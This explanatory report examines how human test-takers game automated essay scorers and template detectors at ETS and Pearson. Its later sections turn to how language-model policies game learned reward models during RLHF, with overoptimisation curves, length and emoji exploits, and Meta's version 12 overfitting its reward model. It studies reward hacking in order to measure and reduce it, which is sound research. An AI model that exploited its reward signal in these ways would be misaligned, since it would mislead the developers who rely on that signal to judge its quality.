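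To check for false alarms, they ran the flag on 434,656 essays from real tests. The abstract reports 76 flagged essays, but the paper's own breakdown adds up to 90. The higher figure is about one essay in 4,800. Human raters had already marked all but one of the flagged essays unscorable or given them a 1, and they had given the remaining essay a 2. The flag would therefore harm hardly any honest writers, especially since flagged essays go to a human rater.

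The study also compared two versions of e-rater, the closest thing to a before-and-after test of an updated engine. ETS's 2016 version, which added features for discourse coherence, overall grammaticality and use of source material, scored BABEL's essays somewhat lower than the 2014 version on three tasks, almost the same on a fourth and the same on the fifth. Two years of improvements therefore left most of the weakness in place. But ETS had made a general upgrade, so the result doesn't show what deliberate retraining on nonsense essays could achieve.

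### The dispute over the flag

Perelman regards the flag as mainly a public relations exercise, because students cannot use BABEL in an exam. It prevents the embarrassing demonstration but does not change the scoring formula that the demonstration exposed. He expects the flag to miss padding and memorised vocabulary, and he points out that without the flag, the new e-rater still gives high scores to nonsense.

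Cahill and colleagues had conceded some of this two years earlier. They wrote that no student was likely to produce such text in a test, and that BABEL's essays are somewhat easier to identify than essays that mix nonsense with reasonable sentences. But they doubted that partial nonsense would fool an engine as well. They cited ETS's experiment, in which 80 to 90% of essays kept the same score after 5% of their words were replaced.

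Perelman has the better argument about what students do. The flag was trained on two widely separated groups of essays, and an essay by a student who has memorised 30 impressive words falls much closer to the honest group. The flag probably won't go off, and e-rater will score the essay with its usual formula. The 5% experiment is only limited evidence that the student would gain little. Researchers could easily test this by replacing 10%, 20% and 40% of the sentences in honest essays with BABEL's and recording the score and the flag at each step. If scores rose before the flag went off, students could game the engine undetected.

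Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure of whether the words in an essay belong together. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and averages the similarity across all pairs of content words in the essay. BABEL's essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five tasks. Honest essays averaged between 0.114 and 0.135 on four of the tasks, with little overlap between the two groups. On the fifth task, where test takers compare two sources, honest essays averaged only 0.103, so a cut-off would either miss many BABEL essays or flag many honest ones.

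Unlike the BABEL flag, this measure might work against nonsense from another source. But it would probably do little against templates, because a memorised paragraph about exercise and health uses words that belong together.

### Measuring how much a trick gains

An organisation needs some way to find out whether a repair has worked. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed testing how susceptible an engine is to specified tricks. The related ETS patent by Higgins and colleagues reduces the before-and-after comparison to one number:

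score lift = average score after the trick − average score before it

If three responses score 1, 2 and 2 before the trick is applied and 2, 2 and 3 afterwards, the average lift is two-thirds of a point. The calculation needs no new human marks because it assumes the trick adds nothing of value. That assumption is safe for pasting the same answer in three times, but less safe for replacing a word with a synonym, which may be a better or worse word.

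Tricks can also work in combination, so the researchers varied three at once. They repeated the response up to two extra times, added up to 30 words from the question, and added up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. With the settings they used, that makes 53 ways to alter a response. They applied these to three engines and ten questions, and looked for the combination with the highest lift. (Picking the highest of 53 averages will exaggerate the lift a little, so it would be better to confirm it on fresh responses.)

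The engines were the three best open-source entries in a competition to score short answers, and they varied greatly. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised one engine's scores by an average of more than a point. All three engines gave some extra credit for words copied from the question. According to Cahill and colleagues' summary of the 2014 article, nobody could have predicted an engine's susceptibility from its design alone. This is a strong reason to test every new version, since a re-fit could introduce a new weakness while fixing an old one.

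The same patent suggests how to adjust an engine that fails. For example, if long responses get too much credit, the engine can flag any response more than four standard deviations longer than average, or give it a low score. If responses averaged 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, the limit would be 700 words, and a student could still pad a 300-word answer to 690. The patent gives no figures for score lift after an adjustment.

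A score lift of zero would not show that gaming no longer helps test-takers. The researchers measure the lift only for the tricks on their list, and they don't compare it with what test-takers would gain by putting the same effort into learning to write.

In these documents, neither Texas nor ETS reports a proper test of re-fitting. Such a test would compare an engine fitted to ordinary essays with one fitted to the same essays plus carefully marked gamed ones, and would include types of gaming absent from both training sets. It would also measure score lift again after writers had practised against the re-fitted engine. Testing organisations may run such experiments privately, and they have reason not to publish the results, because a list of remaining weaknesses would help coaches.

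### Why a new engine can make scores hard to compare

Universities and schools compare scores from different years, so the same essay should get the same score whenever a student writes it. A new engine can change that score even if it is more accurate. In the length example, an honest 500-word essay got a 6 before the re-fit and would get a 4.2 afterwards. A student applying to a course that requires a 5 would qualify with that essay before the re-fit but not after it.

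An organisation can check for this by running the old and new engines on the same set of past essays. If the average score has shifted, it can rescale the new scores to match the old ones, but rescaling can undo the repair. In the length example, both formulas are straight-line functions of length alone, so any rescaling that returns the three honest essays to 2, 4 and 6 also returns the padded essay to 6.

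A more capable engine might lower the scores of only the gamed essays. Matching its average score to the old engine's would then preserve the inflation caused by gaming. For example, if 10% of past essays were gamed and the new engine takes two points off each of those, the overall average falls by 0.2, and matching the averages adds 0.2 to everyone's score. It makes more sense to match the engines on essays that careful raters have judged to be honest.

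Texas re-fits its engine to human raters' scores each year. It then rescores every response with the re-fitted models, so the same engine scores all students in a round. Whether scores are comparable from one year to the next depends partly on the raters. If they become half a point harsher, the re-fitted engine will score lower too, and students' writing across the state will seem to have declined. The sample answers that teachers choose for each score are meant to keep standards steady, though new questions need new samples.

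Perelman similarly asks whether the 2016 e-rater agrees with human raters as well as the earlier version did, and whether it still gives Mandarin speakers from China higher scores than human raters do. An upgrade could improve average accuracy while raising or lowering one group's scores relative to the year before.

A flag that catches few essays causes far less disruption than re-fitting the engine, although detectors can be weak against new tricks. Even if each of the 90 real essays that triggered the BABEL flag lost three points, the average across all 434,656 essays would fall by only about 0.0006 points. Cahill and colleagues wanted a flag that would leave valid responses alone.

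The advantage shrinks when a flag catches a common trick. Suppose a fifth of test takers use a template that earns them an extra point, and a new flag removes that point. People who used the template the year before keep their higher scores, so a university that compares applicants from both years will favour them.

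## Pearson's template detector over repeated releases

Pearson has flagged memorised templates in PTE Academic responses since 2022. Its staff have described what happened over several releases, making this the best-documented case of a testing organisation repairing its scoring, seeing test takers adapt and repairing it again. The two main accounts are the 2024 paper by Hughes and Clesham and *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* by Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025). All the evidence comes from Pearson, and neither paper reports an outside check of the detector.

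According to Hughes and Clesham, PTE Academic's original rules against off-topic answers caught crude templates but often missed more sophisticated ones. After more than five years of research, Pearson added detectors for three tasks: writing an essay, describing an image aloud and retelling a lecture. Each detector gave responses a "gaming score" from 0 to 1, and those above a threshold got no marks.

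### How the detector works

The essay detector takes the response, the question and a list of known templates as input. Pearson splits each template into shorter pieces because test takers mix pieces from several templates. The program slides a window of a few words along the essay and compares it with windows from the templates and the question. It measures similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another, so a small change does not hide a template.

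Suppose the list contains "has divided experts and ordinary people for decades", and a student writes "has divided experts and normal people for decades". An exact comparison of five-word windows finds no match, because every window includes the changed word. A program that allows one changed word per window matches the whole phrase.

The program then counts the words that match no template, the words that do not match the question, and the words that match neither, which Samant and colleagues call "authentic". It records each count and its percentage of the essay, which makes six features. If a 250-word essay has 170 words from a listed template and another 20 from the question, the remaining 60 words, or 24%, count as authentic.

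A random forest, the type of model ETS used for its BABEL flag, turns the six features into the gaming score. Engineers fit it to human judgements, so a higher score means a rater would be more likely to call the essay gamed. The published experiment used a threshold of 0.8. Hughes and Clesham also list the response's coherence among the detector's measurements, but Samant and colleagues do not, so the two papers may describe different versions.

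### Why Pearson updates the list instead of retraining the model

The weakness of this design is that it counts every word the program cannot match as the test taker's own. If the template in the last example were missing from the list, the detector would count 230 of the essay's 250 words as authentic and would almost certainly pass it. Once Pearson adds the template, the count drops to 60, and the same random forest can flag the essay without new human labels or refitting.

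Samant and colleagues considered two common alternatives, fine-tuning a language model on labelled essays and fitting a classifier to counts of words and phrases. They rejected both because such models tend to overfit to the templates in their training data. A classifier might depend on a phrase like "colossal upsurge", which the next template doesn't contain. To retrain it, Pearson would have to collect essays that used the new template, have people label them, refit the model and check that it still worked on everything else. The random forest captures how little original writing raters will tolerate, which probably changes much more slowly than the templates do.

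A longer list increases the risk of flagging good essays, which also contain stock phrases such as "on the contrary". Pearson's researchers therefore review the entries and remove expressions that any organised essay might use. Before choosing a threshold for live use, they also run the detector on recent responses and label a sample of the flagged ones by hand.

Hughes and Clesham describe work on the detector as a continuous cycle. Staff crawl websites and monitor social media for new templates. The original list came from a search for shared passages, which staff regularly repeat. Minor updates extend the list, and major ones change the detection model.

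### How accurate the detector was in tests

For the published experiment, Pearson's experts labelled 319 essays as showing little or no templating, some templating, or significant templating. The researchers combined the first two labels, so the detector only had to identify significant templating. They fitted it to 213 essays and tested it on the other 106.

| Essays | Heavily templated, flagged | Heavily templated, missed | Other essays, flagged | Other essays, passed |
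|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 for fitting | 78 | 32 | 4 | 99 |
| 106 for testing | 32 | 23 | 0 | 51 |

The detector's precision on the test essays was 100%, meaning that a human had labelled every flagged essay as heavily templated. Recall, the share of heavily templated essays that the detector flagged, was 58.2%. Some of the essays it missed contained less template text than those it flagged confidently, and others used templates that were not on the list.

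The samples are so small that finding no false alarms among 51 essays is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 70%. Recall was low partly because Pearson would rather miss a templated essay than give an honest writer a zero.

The human labels were less solid than the 100% suggests. In a separate exercise with a simple yes-or-no label, two readers agreed on 77.25% of 4,000 responses. Each of them flagged about 71% of the responses, so chance alone would have produced 59% agreement, and kappa was only 0.446. Of the 1,141 responses that the first reader passed, the second flagged 443. (Samant and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 4,000, so the 71% is not an estimate of how many test takers use templates.)

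Raters disagree partly because templates are hard to spot one essay at a time. They often give the writer the benefit of the doubt until they have seen nearly the same words several times. Pearson no longer has the original three-level ratings because of its data retention rules, so nobody can check how well raters agreed on the 319 essays.

Hughes and Clesham report a larger check on 2,000 randomly selected essays. Two people rated each essay without knowing its gaming score, and they agreed on 1,530. Among those, the detector flagged 16 essays that both people had passed. Pearson reviewed the 16 and upheld every flag because each essay contained a significant amount of text from known templates. A similar check on 1,000 spoken responses, where the raters agreed on 823, found no false alarms.

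The reviewers may well have been right about the 16 essays, since raters do miss templates they haven't seen before. But the review was partly circular, because those essays had received higher gaming scores for matching a known template. Under Pearson's rules, a human rater calls a response gamed only if it also fails to address the question adequately in the test taker's own words. Hughes and Clesham do not say whether the reviewers applied that second condition. A stronger check would have been to mix the 16 essays with others and give them to outside judges who knew the templates but not the detector's decisions.

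The reported false-alarm rate of about 1% also understates the risk to an honest writer, because the 1,530 essays include those that both raters considered gamed, which cannot produce false alarms. If half of the 1,530 essays were gamed, the 16 false alarms would be about 2% of the rest. The study does not report how many gamed essays the detector missed.

A test taker who gets a zero unfairly can ask for a rescore. According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, two people then mark every extended response, and a third settles any disagreement. But Pearson does not explain individual marks, so the test taker may never learn that a template flag caused the zero.

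### What happened after each release

After the first release, the share of responses that the detector flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues suspected that test takers were using new templates rather than none. They say they confirmed this by inspecting recent responses and watching social media, where influencers and forum users were telling each other that the "algorithm had changed" and that "PTE banned templates".

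Pearson added templates from the web to its list and built new software to find others in test responses. The detection rate jumped with the next release and then fell again as word spread. The same happened with later releases over several months. The researchers compare this to spam filtering, where a new filter prompts senders to change their messages.

The chart of these rises and falls has no percentages or dates, which Pearson removed to protect proprietary information. The written description would fit a fall from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 1%. Readers also can't tell whether a release lost most of its effect in two weeks or two months, so they can't work out how often Pearson would have to update the list to keep up.

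Test takers could notice a change because the current test has only one essay question, which counts for about 31% of the Writing score, so a zero on it should cause an obvious drop. Coaches hear many students' results and would soon see the pattern.

The news can then spread through existing channels. Barrow's *Test Taker Perspectives* reports Pearson's survey of 663 test takers and interviews with 20 of them. One interviewee described social media groups where people post questions they remember after a test. Another had paid 30 Australian dollars for a month's use of a commercial preparation app. A warning about a template could reach many people through such groups, although Barrow did not study how these warnings spread.

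### New templates or less gaming?

A falling detection rate has a more cheerful explanation than the one Pearson's researchers prefer. Perhaps some people stopped using templates because the detector was giving them zeros. Leaving false alarms aside,

share flagged = share of essays that are gamed × share of gamed essays that the detector catches

Suppose 20% of essays are gamed and the detector catches 60% of them, so it flags 12% of all essays. Later it flags only 6%. The share of gamed essays may have halved, or it may have stayed at 20% while the detector's catch rate fell to 30%.

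The next release helps distinguish the two explanations. If only 10% of essays were now gamed, even a perfect detector could flag no more than 10%, apart from false alarms, so a jump back to 12% would show that gaming had not halved. The jumps that Samant and colleagues report likewise show that templates were still in use and that the old list was missing some of them. Together with the new templates they found, this is decent evidence for their interpretation.

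Some test takers may have given up templates while others switched to different ones. The releases also combined longer template lists with changes to the model, so part of each jump may have come from catching templates that had been in use all along. Pearson could test this by running its latest detector on stored essays from every month. If the detection rate held steady between releases, switching would explain the earlier declines. If it fell, some people had probably stopped using templates or moved to ones missing from even the latest list.

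None of this shows how much templates were worth to the people using them. Suppose a student would get 40% of the essay marks unaided, 65% with a template that escapes detection and zero with one that doesn't. If the chance of detection is d, the template raises the average mark when

65 × (1 − d) > 40

which is true when d is below about 38%. At 58% detection, the student would average 27% with the template and would do better without it. If detection decayed to 30%, the average would be 45.5%, and the template would be worth using again. A detector could therefore make templates a bad bet just after each release and a good one before the next.

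A student who needs only one good result might accept worse odds than these, since a student who fails loses a fee and some time but can try again. Neither paper compares how much students gain from using templates with how much the same students could gain by practising their writing.

### Better advice from coaches

Samant and colleagues see one encouraging sign. Since the first releases, online videos have increasingly warned that a template alone will not earn a high score. They tell students to address the question, fill the gaps with more than single words, and make sure their additions are free of errors. The researchers point out that this amounts to telling students to answer the question in correct English.

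That could be real progress, because a template that requires several original sentences about the topic takes more skill to use than one that requires only a noun. If templates require enough original writing, using one becomes as hard as writing an essay. But the same advice helps a templated essay get past the detector. If the student with 60 authentic words out of 250 writes 110 instead, the authentic share rises from 24% to 44% and the gaming score probably falls. The six features count the extra words equally whether they make a good argument or a weak one.

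Samant and colleagues don't say how many videos they looked at, or whether students who followed the new advice wrote better essays. The change in advice shows that coaches noticed the detector, but it is weaker evidence that students are learning more English.

### Human raters for two speaking tasks

Pearson's detector could automatically give zeros only for heavy template use, because raters agree less about lighter use. In 2024 the company announced that people would score the content of every Describe Image and Retell Lecture response alongside the engine. If the two content scores differ at all, a senior rater decides. Western Overseas' *LATEST UPDATE*, a page for prospective test takers, gives the starting date as 4 November 2024. Describe Image and Retell Lecture make up about 44% of the Speaking score in the current test.

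In the procedure Hughes and Clesham describe, the rater also sees a short label from the detector indicating significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. This should help a rater who has never seen a particular template. Pearson also plans to use the raters' decisions to improve the detector, which could pass errors back and forth between them. If a template is missing from the detector's list, the rater will see a label indicating little to no evidence of gaming, which may persuade a doubtful rater to accept the response. That decision then becomes an example for the next version of the detector.

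Pearson field-tested human scoring on 998 people. It calculated their speaking scores under the old procedure and again with human content scores, and the two sets correlated at 0.95. Hughes and Clesham say that scores will not change for people who don't rely on memorised responses.

The correlation can't establish that. It would be the same if everyone had lost five points, and it can stay high even if a few people lose a great deal. Suppose speaking scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and one test taker in 20 loses 20 points while everyone else's score stays the same. If those losses are spread evenly across the ability range, the correlation is still about 0.96. Among 998 people, about 50 would have lost 20 points.

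The raters in the field test also could not see the detector's labels, so the study did not test the procedure Pearson described for live tests. People in a field test usually have less to gain from a high score, so fewer of them may have used templates. A more informative study would have taken live responses that the detector had nearly flagged and reported how their scores changed after people marked them.

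### The wider changes of August 2025

Pearson (2025) announced a revised PTE Academic, effective 7 August 2025, that would use AI alongside human experts "to better detect copied or unoriginal responses". According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a person and the engine both score content on seven of the test's 22 question types, now including the essay. If they disagree, a second person decides the score.

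Those seven question types account for about 54% of the overall score and 77% of the Writing score under Pearson's published weightings. However, people mark only some aspects of each response, and the engine alone still scores pronunciation and fluency. Pearson also says that the human expert "will only see your response", but that answer is about names and photographs, so it is unclear whether raters still receive the detector's labels.

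Human scoring can lower the score of a templated essay even when nobody recognises the template. Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* sets out a content scale from 0 to 6. An essay that attempts the question with little relevant information and "largely generic statements" gets a 2, and one with only generic or repetitive phrasing may get a 1. An essay that does not deal properly with the question because of memorised material gets a 0 for content and no marks for anything else.

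A new template full of empty sentences might therefore pass the detector and still lose most of its content marks, because raters look for specific points and relevant examples. This makes Pearson less dependent on detecting each template. A template user who scores 1 or 2 for content can still earn separate marks for structure, grammar and vocabulary. Human experts also review essays for structure and range of language, but a well-written template supplies both.

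The revised test also has two new speaking tasks. In one, test takers respond to an everyday situation, such as a friend asking for a suggestion. In the other, they summarise a discussion among several people. A template for the summary could supply "the first speaker argued that", but the test taker would still have to understand the argument and restate it. That makes a template less useful, but it may still help, since retelling a lecture makes a similar demand and test takers found templates for that.

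Barrow interviewed people who had tried the new tasks before launch. They generally considered the tasks realistic, and many found the group discussion hard. The interviews did not test whether people could get good marks with memorised answers. Pearson also kept all 20 original question types in the same format, so the older opportunities to use memorised answers remained.

A year earlier, Hughes and Clesham had called for tasks that better resist memorised answers, but they expected highly motivated test takers to learn to game new tasks in time. They argued that no test design will remove the incentive to game the test as long as a score can decide whether someone gets a university place or permanent residency.

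### What has become public in 2026

The evidence on the revised test is indirect so far. E2Language's *PTE in 2026*, a guide from a coaching company, says human reviewers make templates "even more obsolete". That fits the change in advice that Samant and colleagues described, but it does not show how many students have stopped using templates.

In its October trading update, Pearson (2026) said that revenue from English Language Learning had fallen 5% in the third quarter. It attributed the fall partly to the comparison with a strong period for PTE a year earlier, "given test enhancements implemented last year". Pearson didn't mention gaming, but one possible explanation for that strong period is that people had hurried to take the old version before August 2025, perhaps because they expected their templates to stop working or because they didn't want to prepare for two new tasks.

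Test takers may also be getting faster feedback. EdexLive's *Pearson launches AI-powered PTE preparation tool in India* describes an official practice platform, available first in India and China, that scores individual answers immediately. According to Pearson, the platform's scoring follows the official criteria. EdexLive doesn't report whether it includes the template detector. If it does, students could use it to revise their templates, much as they could test essays on practice sites that used e-rater. If it doesn't, a student could get good practice scores with a template that earns a zero in the exam.

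## How iterated RLHF refreshes the reward model, and what four rounds achieve

Pearson has to search websites and past responses to learn which templates people use. A model developer is in a better position, because the policy that games the reward model runs on the developer's own computers. Iterated RLHF uses this access to collect fresh comparisons in every round.

### How quality rises and then falls

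Researchers studying overoptimisation have to measure true quality at many points during training, and human labels for all of them would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They treated its score, called the gold reward, as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Then they trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

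Gold reward first rose and later fell. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward since the start of training and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant α sets how much the policy gains early on, and β sets how quickly further movement erodes the gain.

Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. It falls back to its starting value when d reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak, which corresponds to 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If α were 1 and β were 0.4, gold reward would peak at about 20 nats, and at 148 nats the policy would be no better than before training. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't see the peak.

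Gao and colleagues think gold reward falls mainly because of distribution shift, as the policy's responses become less like the reward model's training data. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the model's score equals gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the score reflects real quality, so gold reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

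A single value of α fitted reward models of all sizes, but larger ones had a smaller β, so they remained more reliable as the policy moved away from familiar text. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

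Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference data, but overoptimization still occurs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula describes it in these methods. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential.

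### The loop, step by step

One round of iterated RLHF has six steps:

1. Have the current policy write two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Ask labellers which response in each pair is better.
3. Decide whether to combine these comparisons with the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new reward model to the chosen comparisons.
5. Choose the policy's starting point, which could be the original model, the latest policy or a blend of the two.
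6. Train the policy against the new reward model, then return to step 1.

Suppose the responses in the first round are 50 to 200 words long, and labellers usually prefer the longer one. The reward model learns that length is good, and training pushes the policy to write 900-word responses. In the second round, labellers compare 900-word responses with 600-word ones and prefer the shorter. A reward model fitted to both sets can learn that length helps up to a point. The length-only essay engine could not learn this from new examples because its score was a straight-line function of length, but a neural network can fit a curve that rises and then falls.

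Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much the loop would help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each new reward model restarts the curve from the policy's current position. Adding up the gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than one round achieves over the same distance. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, as before, the formula gives these gains:

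| KL divergence from the starting policy | Gain in gold reward, one round | Gain in gold reward, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 nats | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 nats | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 225 nats | −1.2 | 7.1 |

The four-round policy does better because it never moves far on a single reward model, so it uses only the steep early part of each curve. But the prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for later research to test, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short. They also noted that the loop does not reduce the errors reflected in α, such as random noise.

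### From video games to chatbots

Researchers saw the need for fresh comparisons before anyone used this method to train chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games, and the researchers fitted a reward predictor to their choices. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the program performed poorly because the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns.

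Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and called it iterated online RLHF. They periodically collected comparisons of newer models' responses and retrained the reward model. A first reward model is trained mostly on mediocre responses, because the untrained policy writes them, so it has little basis for ranking very good ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason reward models become unreliable at high scores, and describes the repeated labelling as effective but expensive and slow.

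Responses from the later models scored higher on Bai and colleagues' final reward model, and paid raters also compared the models' responses. But the iterated version had about 20% more data and better training settings than the one-round version, so fresh data may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which would leave labellers with less to compare in later rounds.

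Meta ran the loop on a far larger scale for Llama 2, collecting more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches (Touvron and colleagues, 2023). As the policy improved, labellers found a much larger share of pairs almost equally good.

Near-ties make each label less informative. When two responses differ in reward by 1, about 19 labels are enough to put labellers' preference for the better one two standard errors from an even split. When they differ by 0.1, labellers prefer the better one only 52.5% of the time, and reaching two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels. Near-ties also make it harder to check whether a reward model has gone out of date. Even a perfect reward model would match only 52.5% of individual labels on pairs that differ by 0.1, so lower accuracy on newer responses may just mean that the pairs are closer in reward.

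*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of iterated RLHF for open-source developers. In each round, the developer uses two policies and adds the new comparisons to all the earlier ones.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since published an unusually detailed account of the loop in a commercial product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. After each release, the team sampled recent conversations, asked trained annotators to compare responses, and refreshed the reward models. The team aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters, which isn't the same as response quality.

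Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials against the previous version. The exception was version 12. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from ordinary users, compared with a typical 50 to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the live trial, how regularly people engaged barely changed, and how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model.

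That happened in the twelfth round, with a reward model recently retrained on new data, so each round of training still had to be limited even when the reward model was refreshed. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and did better. Three releases are not much evidence for setting the limit at 65%, but the gap between the two win rates was visible before any live trial.

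Nie and colleagues also look for exploits directly. They track features such as response length, the number of emojis and the frequency of phrases like "I feel like", and check whether these are higher in preferred responses than in rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair differ too much in length or number of emojis, the team can drop the pair from the reward model's training data. Pearson's staff do similar work on their template list, but Meta's team can apply the filter before the policy learns the exploit.

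Researchers have also shortened the interval between updates. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared several update schedules for a 9-billion-parameter policy. One schedule collected all its comparisons from the original policy. Another refreshed the data after every 25,600 comparisons, then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their original states. The fastest updated both models after every 64 comparisons, without restarting either.

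Earlier methods with such frequent updates improved for a while and then collapsed. The DeepMind team prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal, which slightly raises the probability of each response used in training. They don't establish whether the collapse was overoptimisation or some other instability. Their fix did not change the reward model, so fresh labels were evidently not enough to keep training stable.

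The study's best method also chose more carefully which responses to compare. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 slightly different reward estimates scored them. The labeller then compared the two responses whose ranking the estimates disagreed about most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched the result of 200,000 comparisons of responses from the original policy. The paper's forecast of a thousandfold reduction in comparisons is an extrapolation to a million comparisons. The method could also help against gaming, because the estimates should disagree most about unfamiliar kinds of text, where exploits are likely to be. But an exploit that all 100 estimates overrate equally would not attract extra labels. The labeller was another reward model, which was also used to evaluate the final results, so the study could not have detected a policy that exploited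 that model's errors.

Where a program can check an answer, developers can do without a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues describe rewards that come from running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Such a reward doesn't go out of date when the policy's style changes, although bad code can still pass an incomplete set of tests. However, someone must know the answer in advance, and the check usually covers only the final result. Learned reward models can judge individual steps of reasoning, but Liu and colleagues warn that policies may game these models severely. Advice, conversation and essays have no answer key, so developers still need learned rewards for them.

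Training a model on checkable answers can also reward lucky guesses. Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing between them, and developers can train them by checking the choice against a human label. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models. They therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Since few examples have a human critique, they trained another model to predict this reward for the rest.

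As training changed the critiques, the predictor became less accurate, so the researchers kept updating it during the run. This required no new human work, because software could compare each new critique with the human critique already on file. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for every example. Refreshing a reward model therefore takes less human work when existing human judgements can be reused on new outputs. An ordinary preference label can't be reused this way because it applies only to the two responses the labeller saw.

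### What four rounds achieved in a controlled test

Developers can't observe true quality in a commercial product, so their results don't show whether repeated rounds end overoptimisation or only delay it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* using a simulated labeller, as Gao and colleagues had done for a single round. The labeller was a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Most of the reward models used for training had 70 million parameters, and further tests used models with 160 million.

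In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model determined which answer was better. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they measured gold reward on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and one version with four.

The experiments used a KL penalty of only 0.0001 per nat, so a policy that had moved 200 nats lost just 0.02 in reward. This weak penalty made the first round a severe test. Beyond about 200 nats, gold reward collapsed below zero.

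Later rounds were much better. When the researchers kept all the data and restarted the policy from the base policy each time, the gap between the trained reward model's score and gold reward shrank with every round. (The base policy is the model after it has learned from example answers but before any RLHF.) By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

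| Part of the loop | Options | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Newest only; average or lowest score across rounds; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to the results of keeping all the data |
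| Policy's starting point | Base policy; latest policy; a blend | The base policy was safest; the latest policy often failed to recover |

When the comparisons from every round are kept, the fourth reward model has up to 4,000, while the first had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found almost no learning below about 2,000 comparisons in their setup, so part of the improvement may come simply from having more data. But the versions that used only the newest data, or a fixed-size sample, also did far better in the fourth round than in the first, even though their datasets did not grow. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as the number. A fuller test would add a reward model fitted to 4,000 comparisons from the base policy alone, which Wolf and colleagues did not report.

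Theory also suggests that more data from an unchanged policy has limited value. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true reward can improve, which is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises this limit by only about 10%. They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

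The proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards when choosing which responses to compare. Iterated RLHF breaks this assumption, because earlier labels shape the policy that writes the next pairs. A thousand comparisons from an improved policy may therefore help more than the formula implies. The formula also describes the best gain a policy can achieve, whereas the most striking change in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was at high KL divergence, well past the point where gold reward began to fall.

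### Why the gains flattened

In most versions of iterated RLHF, gold reward improved little after the third round, and all versions still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Gao's formula doesn't predict this plateau, because if α and β stay constant, a fourth round of the same length adds as much gold reward as the first.

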